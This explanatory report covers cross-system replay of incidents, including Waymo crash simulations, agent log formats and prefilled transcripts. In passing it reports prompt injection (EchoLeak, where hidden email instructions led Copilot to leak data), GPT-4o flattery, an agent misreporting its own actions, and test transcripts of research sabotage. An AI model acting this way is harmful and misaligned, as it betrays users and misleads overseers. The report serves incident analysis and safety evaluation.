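For the four crashes that the Waymo Driver made less severe but did not avoid, the probabilities in the 2021 study add up to 1.17 in the original crashes and about 0.63 in the simulations, a reduction of 46%. The overall reduction is much larger because the 12 avoided crashes add nothing to the simulated total.

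Comparing the software with the reference driver shows where the improvement over the original drivers came from. Waymo's early driving prevented 20 of the 36 crashes. An attentive person's reflexes would have prevented ten more, and the software's own reflexes another two. Most of the gain therefore did not require superhuman reactions. Two crashes are weak evidence that the software has better reflexes than an attentive person, although it also had the lower injury risk in all six cases where the reference driver crashed. All six involved a left turn across the car's path, and in three of them the reference driver had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

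The comparison covers only the final moments, because the reference driver took over at the speed and position that the Waymo Driver had chosen. If the Waymo Driver had slowed down early, both scores improved. But in one case, the Waymo Driver approached at the speed limit, while the original driver had been travelling just below it. The reference driver started at the higher speed, could not brake in time and had a slightly worse crash than the real one. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that a future study could put the reference driver in the original driver's position instead, which would show how many of the original drivers would have avoided the crash if they had been paying attention.

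According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo also uses the reference driver as part of its criterion for passing a much broader set of simulated emergencies than the Chandler crashes.

### When a safety driver takes over

Waymo has far better recordings of its own cars than of the Chandler crashes. While it was testing on public roads, a trained operator sat at the wheel and could take control at any time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports what the software would have done if operators had not taken over during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019.

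For each takeover, they gave the software the car's exact position and motion at that moment, along with its recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve, since a real driver might have reacted to the car's new path.

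More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact. The simulations produced 29 contacts, and the cars had 18 in reality, including one during 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Most of the 47 were minor. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, five of them in simulation. In one of the five, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the collision. Without the simulations, the company's record would have left out all five, because its operators had prevented them.

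The researchers used the software that was running at the time of each takeover because Waymo had since used these events to improve the software, which would have given a newer version an unfair advantage. Any developer that replays an old incident on a new model has the same problem if the incident influenced the model's training. Scanlon and colleagues caution that Waymo might also end up tuning its software to the Chandler crashes if it judged the software by that small set alone.

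Schwall and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Their model gives one response to each situation, but real people vary. Some of the 29 simulated collisions might not have happened, and some takeovers that looked harmless in simulation might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. In one case, they assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road was too impaired or tired to react at all. The simulations also stop at the first impact, so they miss any second collision. Finally, 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate the rate of severe crashes, which is one reason Waymo turned to the Chandler files.

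### Scenarios from crash reports

Reconstructing crashes by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to automate it. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models that interpret images and text. They read the sketch and written summary in a US government crash report, then describe the road and the events in the OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO formats, respectively. The reports often lack exact speeds and distances, so a search algorithm tries different values until only the right vehicles collide.

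The system did much better at producing a crash than at reproducing the one in the report. In a test on 50 reports, 92% of the generated scenarios contained a collision, compared with 8% when an AI model wrote them without this help. The number of road users was right in 98% of the scenarios, but the vehicles' initial relative positions were right in only a little over 60%. In a separate test on 100 reports, the system got the number of lanes right about half the time.

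The high collision rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the algorithm was searching for values that cause a collision. In the braking example, such a search could settle on a gap of 30 m or 50 m. The slower driver would crash at either distance, but the faster driver would crash only at 30 m. A scenario like this can still help find weaknesses in driving software, but it can't show whether the software would have prevented the crash in the report.

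Zhou starts from better evidence, a Chinese database in which every crash was filmed, but also doesn't rerun individual crashes. Zhou uses 143 reconstructed crashes between two cars to set typical ranges for the speeds of both cars in a rear-end crash, the gap between them and the braking of the car in front. Combining these values in every possible way gives 60,480 scenarios. Unlike the encounter models used for aircraft, this grid gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, so the share of scenarios in which a car crashes is a poor guide to how often it would crash on the road.

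Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, aim for realistic crashes in general. Their tool, CrashSim, takes a recording of ordinary traffic, finds a real crash with a similar pattern and steers the simulated vehicles towards a comparable collision. When the researchers compared the full set of generated crashes with crash statistics, they found that about 9% would have to be of a different type to match the real mix of five broad crash types. The tool is less accurate about the moments before impact, when its simulated drivers do too little to avoid the crash. Emergency reactions take up 22% of the build-up to a generated crash, compared with 32% for a real one.

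### Which systems faced the same crashes?

Of these studies, Peng and colleagues' comes closest to a cross-system comparison, because they ran five driving programs on their generated crashes. The programs' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.08 in ordinary traffic but by 0.58 in the crash scenarios. However, the five were research programs that plan a car's path, not companies' complete driving systems, and the crashes were not reconstructions of particular events. Zhou tested one company's software, Baidu's Apollo, but no competitor's.

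Each company tested only its own driving system. An outside firm reconstructed the Chandler crashes, but Waymo chose which ones to include, ran the simulations and designed the reference driver. Claims Journal (2021), an insurance trade publication, noted that the first study was not an independent assessment. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, examined fatal crashes involving lorries between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reports that 29 of the 32 crashes were relevant to Aurora's business, and that its software avoided all 29 in simulation. Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions* describes these 29 as the cases in which its software could have been driving the initiating vehicle. The result is therefore comparable to Waymo's 52 out of 52 and has the same weakness.

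None of these studies independently tested several companies' systems on the same reconstructed crashes. The published scores can't be compared either, because the companies used different crashes and simulators. An independent evaluator with access to both Waymo's and Aurora's systems would still struggle to find crashes that suit both, because Waymo's study covered cars on mapped city streets with speed limits of up to 45 mph, while Aurora's covered heavy lorries on a long-distance freight route.

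## What must an agent's log contain?

Researchers had to rebuild the Chandler crashes because nobody had recorded what the drivers could see. A language-model agent receives its inputs as data, mostly text, so its operator can store them exactly as they arrived. Whether anyone can rerun an incident later depends on what the operator decided to store beforehand.

An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that runs it, known as *scaffolding*. At each step, the scaffolding assembles the model's input, which includes the *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and any saved notes or retrieved documents. The model then either replies or asks to use a tool. If it asks for a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model usually retains nothing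 between calls, so the scaffolding must supply the whole conversation each time.

A *trajectory log* is the ordered record of these steps. For the kettle refund, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Input to the model (o₁) | System prompt; definitions of the tools search_orders, look_up_customer and refund_order; J. Marsh's message about a cracked kettle |
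| 10:14:04 | Tool call (a₁) | search_orders, name "J. Marsh" |
| 10:14:05 | Tool result (o₂) | Order 1041, kettle, £40; order 1042, kettle, £90 |
| 10:14:07 | Tool call (a₂) | refund_order, order 1042 |
| 10:14:08 | Tool result (o₃) | £90 refund confirmed |
| 10:14:10 | Reply to the customer (a₃) | The money is on its way |

These lines don't show that anything went wrong. Both tools worked, and the customer received a reassuring answer. The shop has to add the outcome to the record later, once somebody notices that the £90 went to the wrong person.

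An evaluator needs the exact content of the first three lines to give the history h₂ to a candidate. The same-system control also requires the source system's policy A (the original model, its settings and its scaffolding). A branching replay also requires working tools and the data behind them.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

The log must hold every message in full and in order. Suppose the customer mentioned that the kettle had cost £40, but the log kept only a summary, "customer reports cracked kettle". The source system had the price, which distinguished the two orders, and ignored it. A candidate given only the summary could not tell the orders apart. If it also refunded order 1042, an evaluator would wrongly judge the two systems equally careless.

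The log must contain the text of the system prompt that was in force at the time, not a link to the current version, because a system prompt can cause an incident by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, after a change to its system prompt. An evaluator who replayed those conversations without the changed prompt would probably find nothing wrong with Grok.

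The log must record the exact model version as well as the product name, because developers update models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. If a log recorded only "GPT-4o", a control run meant to use the same system months later could test a version without that fault. The log must also record the scaffolding's version for the same reason.

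The log should also record the sampling settings, which affect how the model chooses its words. A model gives each possible next *token* (a word or part of one) a score zᵢ, and picks token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the *temperature*. Suppose the choice between the two orders comes down to one token, and at T = 1 the source system refunds order 1042 in 60% of runs and order 1041 in the rest. The odds are 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, which raises the share of wrong refunds to 69%. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. An evaluator who had to guess the temperature could therefore badly misjudge how often the source system fails. The random seed matters less. It can help to reproduce one particular run of the source system, but it has no equivalent meaning for a different model.

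Without the tool definitions, an evaluator cannot tell what the source system could have done. If the shop had never given its agent the look_up_customer tool, a candidate that received it would have an unfair advantage.

Logging software may shorten long tool results to save space. If it cut the search result after the first order, the candidate would see only order 1041, refund it and pass without facing the ambiguity. Scaffolding also sometimes shortens a result before the model receives it. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not observe all the error messages. If the log held only the full result, a candidate would get information the source system never had. The operator should keep both versions, and the evaluator should use the one the model received.

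Saved notes and retrieved documents can explain an otherwise puzzling action. The shop's agent might have had a note from an earlier conversation that J. Marsh had bought a £90 kettle. If the log omits that note, the refund looks like a guess, and the candidate does not see the misleading evidence. If someone can edit or delete the original note, the log must contain its text as well as its identifier.

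Permissions determine what damage an agent can do. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until it became unusable. If the replay environment blocked such changes, a candidate that issued the same commands would get only error messages and might look safe.

The time of the incident can matter to the decision as well as to the order of events. Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days, and an evaluator reruns the incident four months later without setting the clock back. A candidate might refuse to refund either order because both are now too old. The evaluator could mistake this for caution, but would learn nothing about how the candidate handles two customers with the same name.

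Finally, a branching replay needs a snapshot of the files or databases as they stood at the branching point. If the shop has since corrected its mistake and the live database lists order 1042 as "refunded in error", the candidate can read the answer there. Some of the information in the snapshot never appears in the conversation. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

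### Requirements for different uses

A log can be good enough for an investigator to read and still be useless for a rerun:

| Item | To read the incident | To rerun the source system | To run a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | A faithful summary may be enough | Exact text | Exact text, translated if necessary |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Helpful | Exact text | Exact text, translated if necessary |
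| Source model and its settings | Name and version | The same version, still available, with the same settings | Not needed |
| Source scaffolding | A description | The same code | Enough detail to build an equivalent |
| Permissions and time | Helpful | Needed if they affect the decision | Needed if they affect the decision |
| Files and databases | Not needed | Needed beyond one step, unless the system repeats the recorded calls | Needed beyond one step, because the candidate may make new calls |

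A log used for a cross-system replay with a same-system control has to meet the requirements for both kinds of run. If the developer has retired the source model, an evaluator can still test candidates on the log but can no longer run the control.

### Which information points to which cause?

Ezell and colleagues ask what information an investigator would need to work out why an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into three kinds. *System factors* are present wherever the agent works, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are specific to the situation, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent found. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like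 a person.

The kettle refund could involve all three. The shop's scaffolding had no check for customers with the same name, the search tool returned two orders for one name, and the agent treated a matching name as proof of identity. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the mistake.

Different kinds of cause require different evidence. Tool versions, tool states and user prompts help to identify contextual factors, while change logs and records from the scaffolding help to identify system factors. The agent's responses, actions and *reasoning traces* (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) can help to identify all three kinds of cause. According to Ezell and colleagues, the system's configuration, such as its version and temperature, and access to the model itself are mainly useful for rerunning an incident.

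Reasoning traces are especially hard for outsiders to get. The developer may have them when the user and the investigator do not, and voluntary incident databases usually leave them out. In the kettle case, a trace might show whether the agent noticed the second order, but it would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Private traces also make a same-system control harder to run. If the source model received its own earlier reasoning at each step, an evaluator without that reasoning cannot recreate the model's input.

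The paper illustrates the problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, but the public advisories left out so much of what happened inside the system that Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the records of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. They could also use the email and the prompts to test other office assistants.

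Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model version and non-sensitive settings, but suggest redacting the activity logs. Developers would keep the complete logs and share them if investigators asked. This protects users' privacy, but the report alone would rarely be enough for a rerun. The proposal covers most of the fields a replay needs, including the state of tools before and after the agent used them. It is still a proposal, and it describes access to the system that caused the harm, not to other companies' systems.

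### Current log formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that monitoring products from different companies can use the same data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for calls to language models and tools. By default, a log of the kettle refund could include the model the agent requested, the exact version that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens and the names of the tools. It would not include the customer's message, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the search result or the number of the refunded order. The conventions leave these out because they take up space and often contain personal data, but operators can choose to record them all.

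With those options on, the log can support a frozen-prefix replay if the operator records the messages in full, though the conventions allow shortening them. For retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry's conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score, so the text is saved only if the operator also records the messages that contained it. These fields can't be used to restore a database to its earlier state.

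*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry conventions all still had the status "Development" in December 2026, and that field names could change. Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry for AI anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers export traces of Claude-based agents through OpenTelemetry. More operators will therefore have logs, though many may have no content to replay.

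Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records much more. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, each model-call record includes the input messages, available tools, settings and output. The record can also hold the raw request to the model's provider, so an evaluator can check exactly what the model received.

Recording every input in full soon produces enormous files. If each step adds m words to the conversation, N calls to the model together contain

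m(1 + 2 + … + N) = mN(N + 1)/2

words of input. For 100 steps, that is 5,050m words, although the conversation is only 100m words long. Inspect now stores repeated messages only once. Together with better compression, this makes the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Storage costs are therefore a weaker reason for discarding content than they first appear.

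Inspect, which UK AISI still updates, is for tests, not for deployed products. An evaluator who uses it usually has the code for the test environment and can restart it. A shop whose agent runs on other software would have neither an Inspect log nor a copy of its database from the day of the incident.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, focus on proving that a log is genuine. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format, partly to help companies meet legal duties to keep records. To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires *hashes* instead. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute the code and check that it matches, but can't recover the data from the code. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes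 a record, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next.

In this format, the kettle log would show that the agent called refund_order at 10:14:07, with a hash in place of the order number. The outcome would probably read "success", since the refund went through. An investigator might identify the order by hashing a refund request for every order in the shop's database until one matched. They could not recover the customer's message this way, because there are too many possible messages to try. The audit trail alone is therefore not enough to rerun the incident. The draft's section on "replay" is about attacks in which someone resends an old command.

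However, an operator may keep the raw data in a separate system and use the hashes to show that nobody has altered it since. This could be valuable in a test between competitors, because the company supplying the recording has a motive to edit it. Sharif's draft is an individual submission, not an adopted standard. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning traces and details of the environment. One of its seven goals is to let different companies translate their own logs into this format, which would remove some of the work of giving one agent's history to another. The goals mostly concern evidence, auditing and compliance, and do not include rerunning an incident. The February 2026 version expired in August.

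The March 2026 proposal by Vispute and Kadam adds the agent's stated reasons to the record of its actions. At each step, the agent writes down what it intends to do, what it concluded from the result and how that changes its plan. In the kettle case, the entry after the search might read "two orders match; refund the more expensive one". An analyst could then search thousands of records for cases in which an agent noticed an ambiguity and went ahead anyway.

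Agents write these entries themselves and may get them wrong or rationalise a choice after the fact. In one type of error from the researchers' own deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam therefore propose that separate software intercept each tool call and compare it with the agent's account. This can reveal when an agent has misreported an action, but not whether its stated reasons are false.

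The proposal offers three ways to use a record. *Narrate* mode presents the steps for a person to read and runs nothing. *Mock* mode is the open-loop test described earlier, in which a different model or prompt works from the recorded tool results. *Live* mode runs the original plan again on the real systems as they are now, to check whether a fault has gone away. It is not a branching replay, because it doesn't restore the surroundings to their earlier state. In the kettle case, narrate mode would help the shop understand the refund and mock mode would test how another model interprets the two orders, but live mode could send another £90 to the wrong customer.

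Vispute and Kadam have written a reference implementation and tried the format in a preliminary deployment, but their paper gives no results from its planned evaluation. By default, the software keeps 50 records for up to 14 days, unless someone marks a record for longer storage. If the other J. Marsh noticed the unexpected £90 only on a monthly bank statement, the record would probably be gone.

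### Could these logs support a test of a competitor's system?

None of these formats was designed for replaying one company's incident on a competitor's complete system. OpenTelemetry is for monitoring, and the IETF drafts are for auditing. Mock mode replaces the model, but it is meant to help an organisation check a new model or prompt for its own agent. Inspect can run many companies' models, but it runs them on tests that an evaluator has prepared.

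Lookspan, a small monitoring tool, comes closer in one respect. *Replay & diff* describes how a developer can use it to send a captured prompt to another model, including one from a different provider, and compare the cost, speed and output. Lookspan records prompts and replies by default. But it replays a single prompt and does not rebuild the tools and data that an agent would need to continue.

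To make such tests possible, an operator could record the messages, tool definitions and results using OpenTelemetry with full content capture, and protect them from later editing with a chain of hashes. The operator would still have to save the databases, permissions and scaffolding separately. Even then, the recording would contain the source system's tool names and message format, which a competitor's system might not accept.

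## How can one system's inputs be given to a system built differently?

Researchers could replace TCAS with ACAS X because the two had identical input and output formats. Cars, software agents and chatbots from different companies rarely share formats. An *interface mismatch* is a difference in sensors, tools, instructions or message format that prevents a candidate system from receiving the recorded inputs unchanged. Evaluators handle this by writing an *adapter*, a program that converts the recording into something the candidate accepts and converts the candidate's output back. Some of their choices in writing the adapter can determine which system looks safer.

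### Cars with different sensors

Suppose a car with a camera behind its windscreen records a near miss with a cyclist, and an evaluator wants to use the recording to test a van with cameras on its roof. The van's cameras would have seen the cyclist from higher up, perhaps over a parked car that blocked the lower view. The van may also need data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the car may not have had a lidar sensor.

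One solution is to rebuild the scene in three dimensions and generate the data that the van's sensors would have received. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with more than 100 hours of footage from roadside cameras at 15 junctions in Beijing. Their software tracked the road users, and they loaded 800 clips of the resulting movements into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each clip they chose one vehicle and gave it six simulated cameras, five radars and a lidar. An evaluator could fit a different candidate's sensors to the same vehicle.

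However, as with the care robot's "shadow" label, every candidate inherits the tracking software's mistakes. The researchers also replaced each vehicle with a stock model of similar type and size, so a ladder sticking out of the back of a lorry would be lost. Other simulators recreate the scene's appearance from the original camera and lidar data, which can preserve such details. But according to *AETHER* (2026), the recreated scene becomes less accurate as the candidate moves away from the recorded path.

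The other solution is to skip the sensors and give the candidate a list of objects with their positions and movements. *Dash2Sim* (2026) extracts such lists from ordinary dashcam videos of roadworks, including the cones and warning signs, and passes them to a simulator for path-planning software. Any planner that accepts the format can take the test, whatever cameras its maker uses. But the test leaves out perception. Even if the van's software would have mistaken the cyclist for a signpost, it receives the correct label and brakes. The test can therefore reveal bad planning, but not whether the complete vehicle would have avoided the cyclist.

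The software in two cars can differ in what it detects even when the cars have the same kind of camera. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) isolates the effect of camera position by simulating identical scenes from an SUV and a small car, with the same number of cameras and the same lenses. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) extends the idea to many camera layouts. An evaluator could use such paired scenes to estimate how much of a candidate's failure comes from unfamiliar camera angles.

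### Agents with different tools

Any language model can read an agent's recording, but the candidate may have different tools. In the kettle case, the source system's refund_order tool needs only an order number. Suppose the candidate's refund tool also requires the customer's email address and rejects the request if the address doesn't match the order.

The adapter could fill in the address from the shop's database. The candidate could then refund order 1042 as easily as the source system did, because the adapter would have removed the check that protects the other J. Marsh. The adapter could instead let the candidate ask for the address, but the recording doesn't contain the customer's answer. The evaluator could also give the candidate the source system's tools, which would test the candidate's model without its company's safeguard. All three choices are defensible, and they could produce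 quite different rates of wrong refunds.

Permissions raise the same problem. If the candidate's product needs a manager's approval for refunds above £50, it can't send £90 to the wrong person on its own, whichever order its model chooses. Models also differ in how much text they can take in at once. If the recorded conversation is too long for the candidate, it has to be shortened, which may remove a detail such as the kettle's price.

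A bad fit between a model and its tools can also look like caution. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models in four kinds of scaffolding (*harnesses*). In one test, each combination attempted 100 office-style tasks four times. Kimi K2.7 finished every attempt normally in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it finished only 88% of attempts normally but scored 70. In Pi CLI, 40.5% of attempts included a point where the model announced an action in its reasoning but then produced neither an action nor a reply. These missing actions don't explain Pi CLI's low score, since the other attempts did about as badly. But in a replay of the kettle incident, a candidate that announced a refund and never issued it would be recorded as perfectly safe.

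### The model or the product?

An evaluator can put both models in the same scaffolding, with the same instructions, tools and limits, or test each company's product as sold. Invented rates of wrong refunds for the kettle case show how far the answers can differ:

| | Source company's scaffolding | Candidate company's scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60% | 10% |
| Candidate model | 40% | 5% |

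The products' rates are 60% and 5%, a difference of 55 percentage points. A shop choosing between the two suppliers needs this figure, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. Moving the source model into the other company's scaffolding removes 50 of those points, so the source company could fix most of its problem without changing its model. The altitude limit played a similar role in the Washington collision.

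Comparing the models in common scaffolding gives a difference of 20 points in one case and 5 in the other. If r(M, S) is the rate of wrong refunds for model M in scaffolding S, with 1 for the source company and 2 for the candidate's, the change in the gap is

[r(M₁, S₁) − r(M₂, S₁)] − [r(M₁, S₂) − r(M₂, S₂)] = (60 − 40) − (10 − 5) = 15 points

How much safer one model is than another can depend on the scaffolding they run in, which statisticians call an *interaction*. When the interaction is large, no single number describes the difference in safety. Testing both models in common scaffolding shows which does better under those settings, but can't predict how either company's product would have treated the customer.

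Changing the scaffolding can reverse the ranking of two models. On 45 software-repair tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1% in Codex CLI, ahead of MiniMax M3 at 30.6%. In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% and DeepSeek 32.2%. They matched the permissions, budgets and stopping conditions but kept each scaffolding's own prompts and way of working.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a comparison of models is valid only if the evaluator fixes and discloses the scaffolding or tests every model in several. They cite a public leaderboard of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffolding and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffolding. *The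 Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three kinds of scaffolding and found that each kind had its own typical failures, largely regardless of the model. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out. These studies measured success at tasks rather than harm, so they don't show how much scaffolding matters in an incident, but they give evaluators reason to check its effect before blaming the model.

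To fill in all four cells of the table, an evaluator needs clear rules about what changes and what stays the same. When *MedicalHarness* (2026) swaps one scaffolding for another, it keeps the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and random seeds fixed. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules change with the scaffolding, because they are part of it. The evaluator also needs access to both companies' scaffolding, which competitors have little reason to provide.

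Using the same scaffolding for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the evaluator uses the source company's tool format, that company's model may have an advantage because the company trained it on that format. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a purpose-built scaffolding, with no special prompts or retry rules for any model, and checked that the scaffolding didn't favour one developer's models. This makes the models easier to compare, but a model that normally relies on its own company's retry rules has to work without them.

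### One chatbot through two interfaces

Chatbots have fewer tools to translate, but the product built around the model may still insert a system prompt and notes from earlier conversations, filter the replies, or send sensitive messages to a different model. Evaluators usually bypass the product and use the *application programming interface* (API), which lets software send messages to a model directly.

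A Princeton-led audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), measured how much this matters by testing ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT website. The researchers used the same 14 opening messages, about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and signs of mania, with all four combinations of model and interface. This made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. For the website, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

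Two research assistants graded every reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several in one reply. The average totals per turn were:

| | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, negative | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| ChatGPT-4o, positive | 0.29 | 2.39 |
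| ChatGPT-5, negative | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| ChatGPT-5, positive | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the product. ChatGPT-5 showed less through the API, but the difference was smaller than the standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42, so chance could easily explain it. ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o through both interfaces, which supports the ranking. The size of its advantage is much less certain, because ChatGPT-4o showed 6.5 times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5 through the API but 3.3 times as much in the product.

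ChatGPT-4o's API version began the conversations with much more escalation and reinforcement of delusions than its other interface, but the two had converged after about turn 15. Testing only opening messages would therefore have shown a bigger difference than testing the ends of long conversations.

OpenAI's documentation says that the API version of ChatGPT-5 in this test points to the model used in ChatGPT. The researchers list several reasons the results could still differ, including system prompts, safety filters, tools, further training and the routing of sensitive conversations to other models. They couldn't tell which of these mattered. They used temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next but left the effect of memory untested.

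ChatGPT-5's behaviour through the API also changed over time. The researchers compared their October 2025 results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the project that had supplied the opening messages. GPT-5 was the grader both times. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results had hardly changed, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. A model name in a log can therefore refer to a system that behaves differently two months later.

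These results favour testing the product, but that is hard to do with a replay. A chat website accepts only the user's messages, so the evaluator can't insert the source system's old replies and start in the middle. Sending only the recorded user messages makes the test open loop, and those messages may not fit the candidate's replies. Through the API, the evaluator can supply both sides of the conversation, but this also has a drawback.

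### Borrowed words

The API labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. In a frozen-prefix replay, the evaluator usually labels the source system's replies "assistant", so the candidate receives them as its own. If the kettle replay starts after the refund, the candidate appears to have already told the customer that the money is on its way.

Labeling a mistake as a model's own can make the model less likely to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents the same error either as the user's or as the model's. Fourteen models without extended reasoning had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning they often corrected an error from the user but missed the same error when it was presented as their own. The size of the effect depends on the artificial errors in the test. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models also rated identical outputs as less harmful when the outputs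 appeared to be their own, and extra reasoning did not remove the bias.

The wording matters as well as the label. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading different models' answers. The measure is the *entropy*

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more options. In a comparison of five models, each had the lowest entropy on its own text. For models with around 70 billion parameters, other models' text raised the average by 0.1 to 0.4. If the kettle candidate would choose order 1042 in 5% of runs after its own words, the entropy of that choice is about 0.20. An increase of 0.22 would correspond to choosing it in 15% of runs. The study did not measure decisions like this one, but the example shows how a modest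 rise in uncertainty could triple a rare error.

A candidate may also recognise that it did not write the earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless either-or questions, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's side of the conversation, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

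Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm about text it had really written. The rate was 9% when the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the case most similar to a replay. In another 28% of those cases, the model went back to its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign. An evaluator can't rule out the problem by searching the candidate's answers for complaints about the transcript. In a separate test of 14 models, fewer than 1% of replies mentioned tampering when the researchers simply asked the models to continue.

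This makes a good result in an incident replay ambiguous. If the candidate abandons the source system's harmful plan, it may have recognised the harm, or it may have returned to its own habits because the plan did not fit them. It might have continued the plan if it had written the earlier steps itself. Wang and colleagues also gave models invented transcripts of serious misbehaviour, such as sabotaging research. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of these transcripts. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so they couldn't tell how often it would disown its own misbehaviour.

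Software can also reveal to the tested model that a transcript is not its own. When the researchers reloaded GPT-5.2 transcripts into the testing framework Inspect, one loading method added hidden tags containing message identifiers. Inspect's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested model received them. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own. On one set of chat transcripts, its detection rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On a set of programming tasks, the rate was lower with the tags than without them. An evaluator therefore needs to check the raw requests that Inspect can store, not just the readable transcript.

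### Reducing the effect of borrowed words

The most honest remedy is to label the earlier replies as another assistant's, so that the candidate doesn't receive a false account of what it did. In the kettle example, the evaluator could give the candidate the transcript as a document and ask it to take over from a colleague. But the findings on self-correction suggest that the candidate would criticise the refund more readily than if it had made the refund itself. This is a fair test for a shop that plans to hand conversations from one agent to another. For other uses, it probably makes the candidate look safer than it is. Running the replay with both labels would at least show how much the label changes the result.

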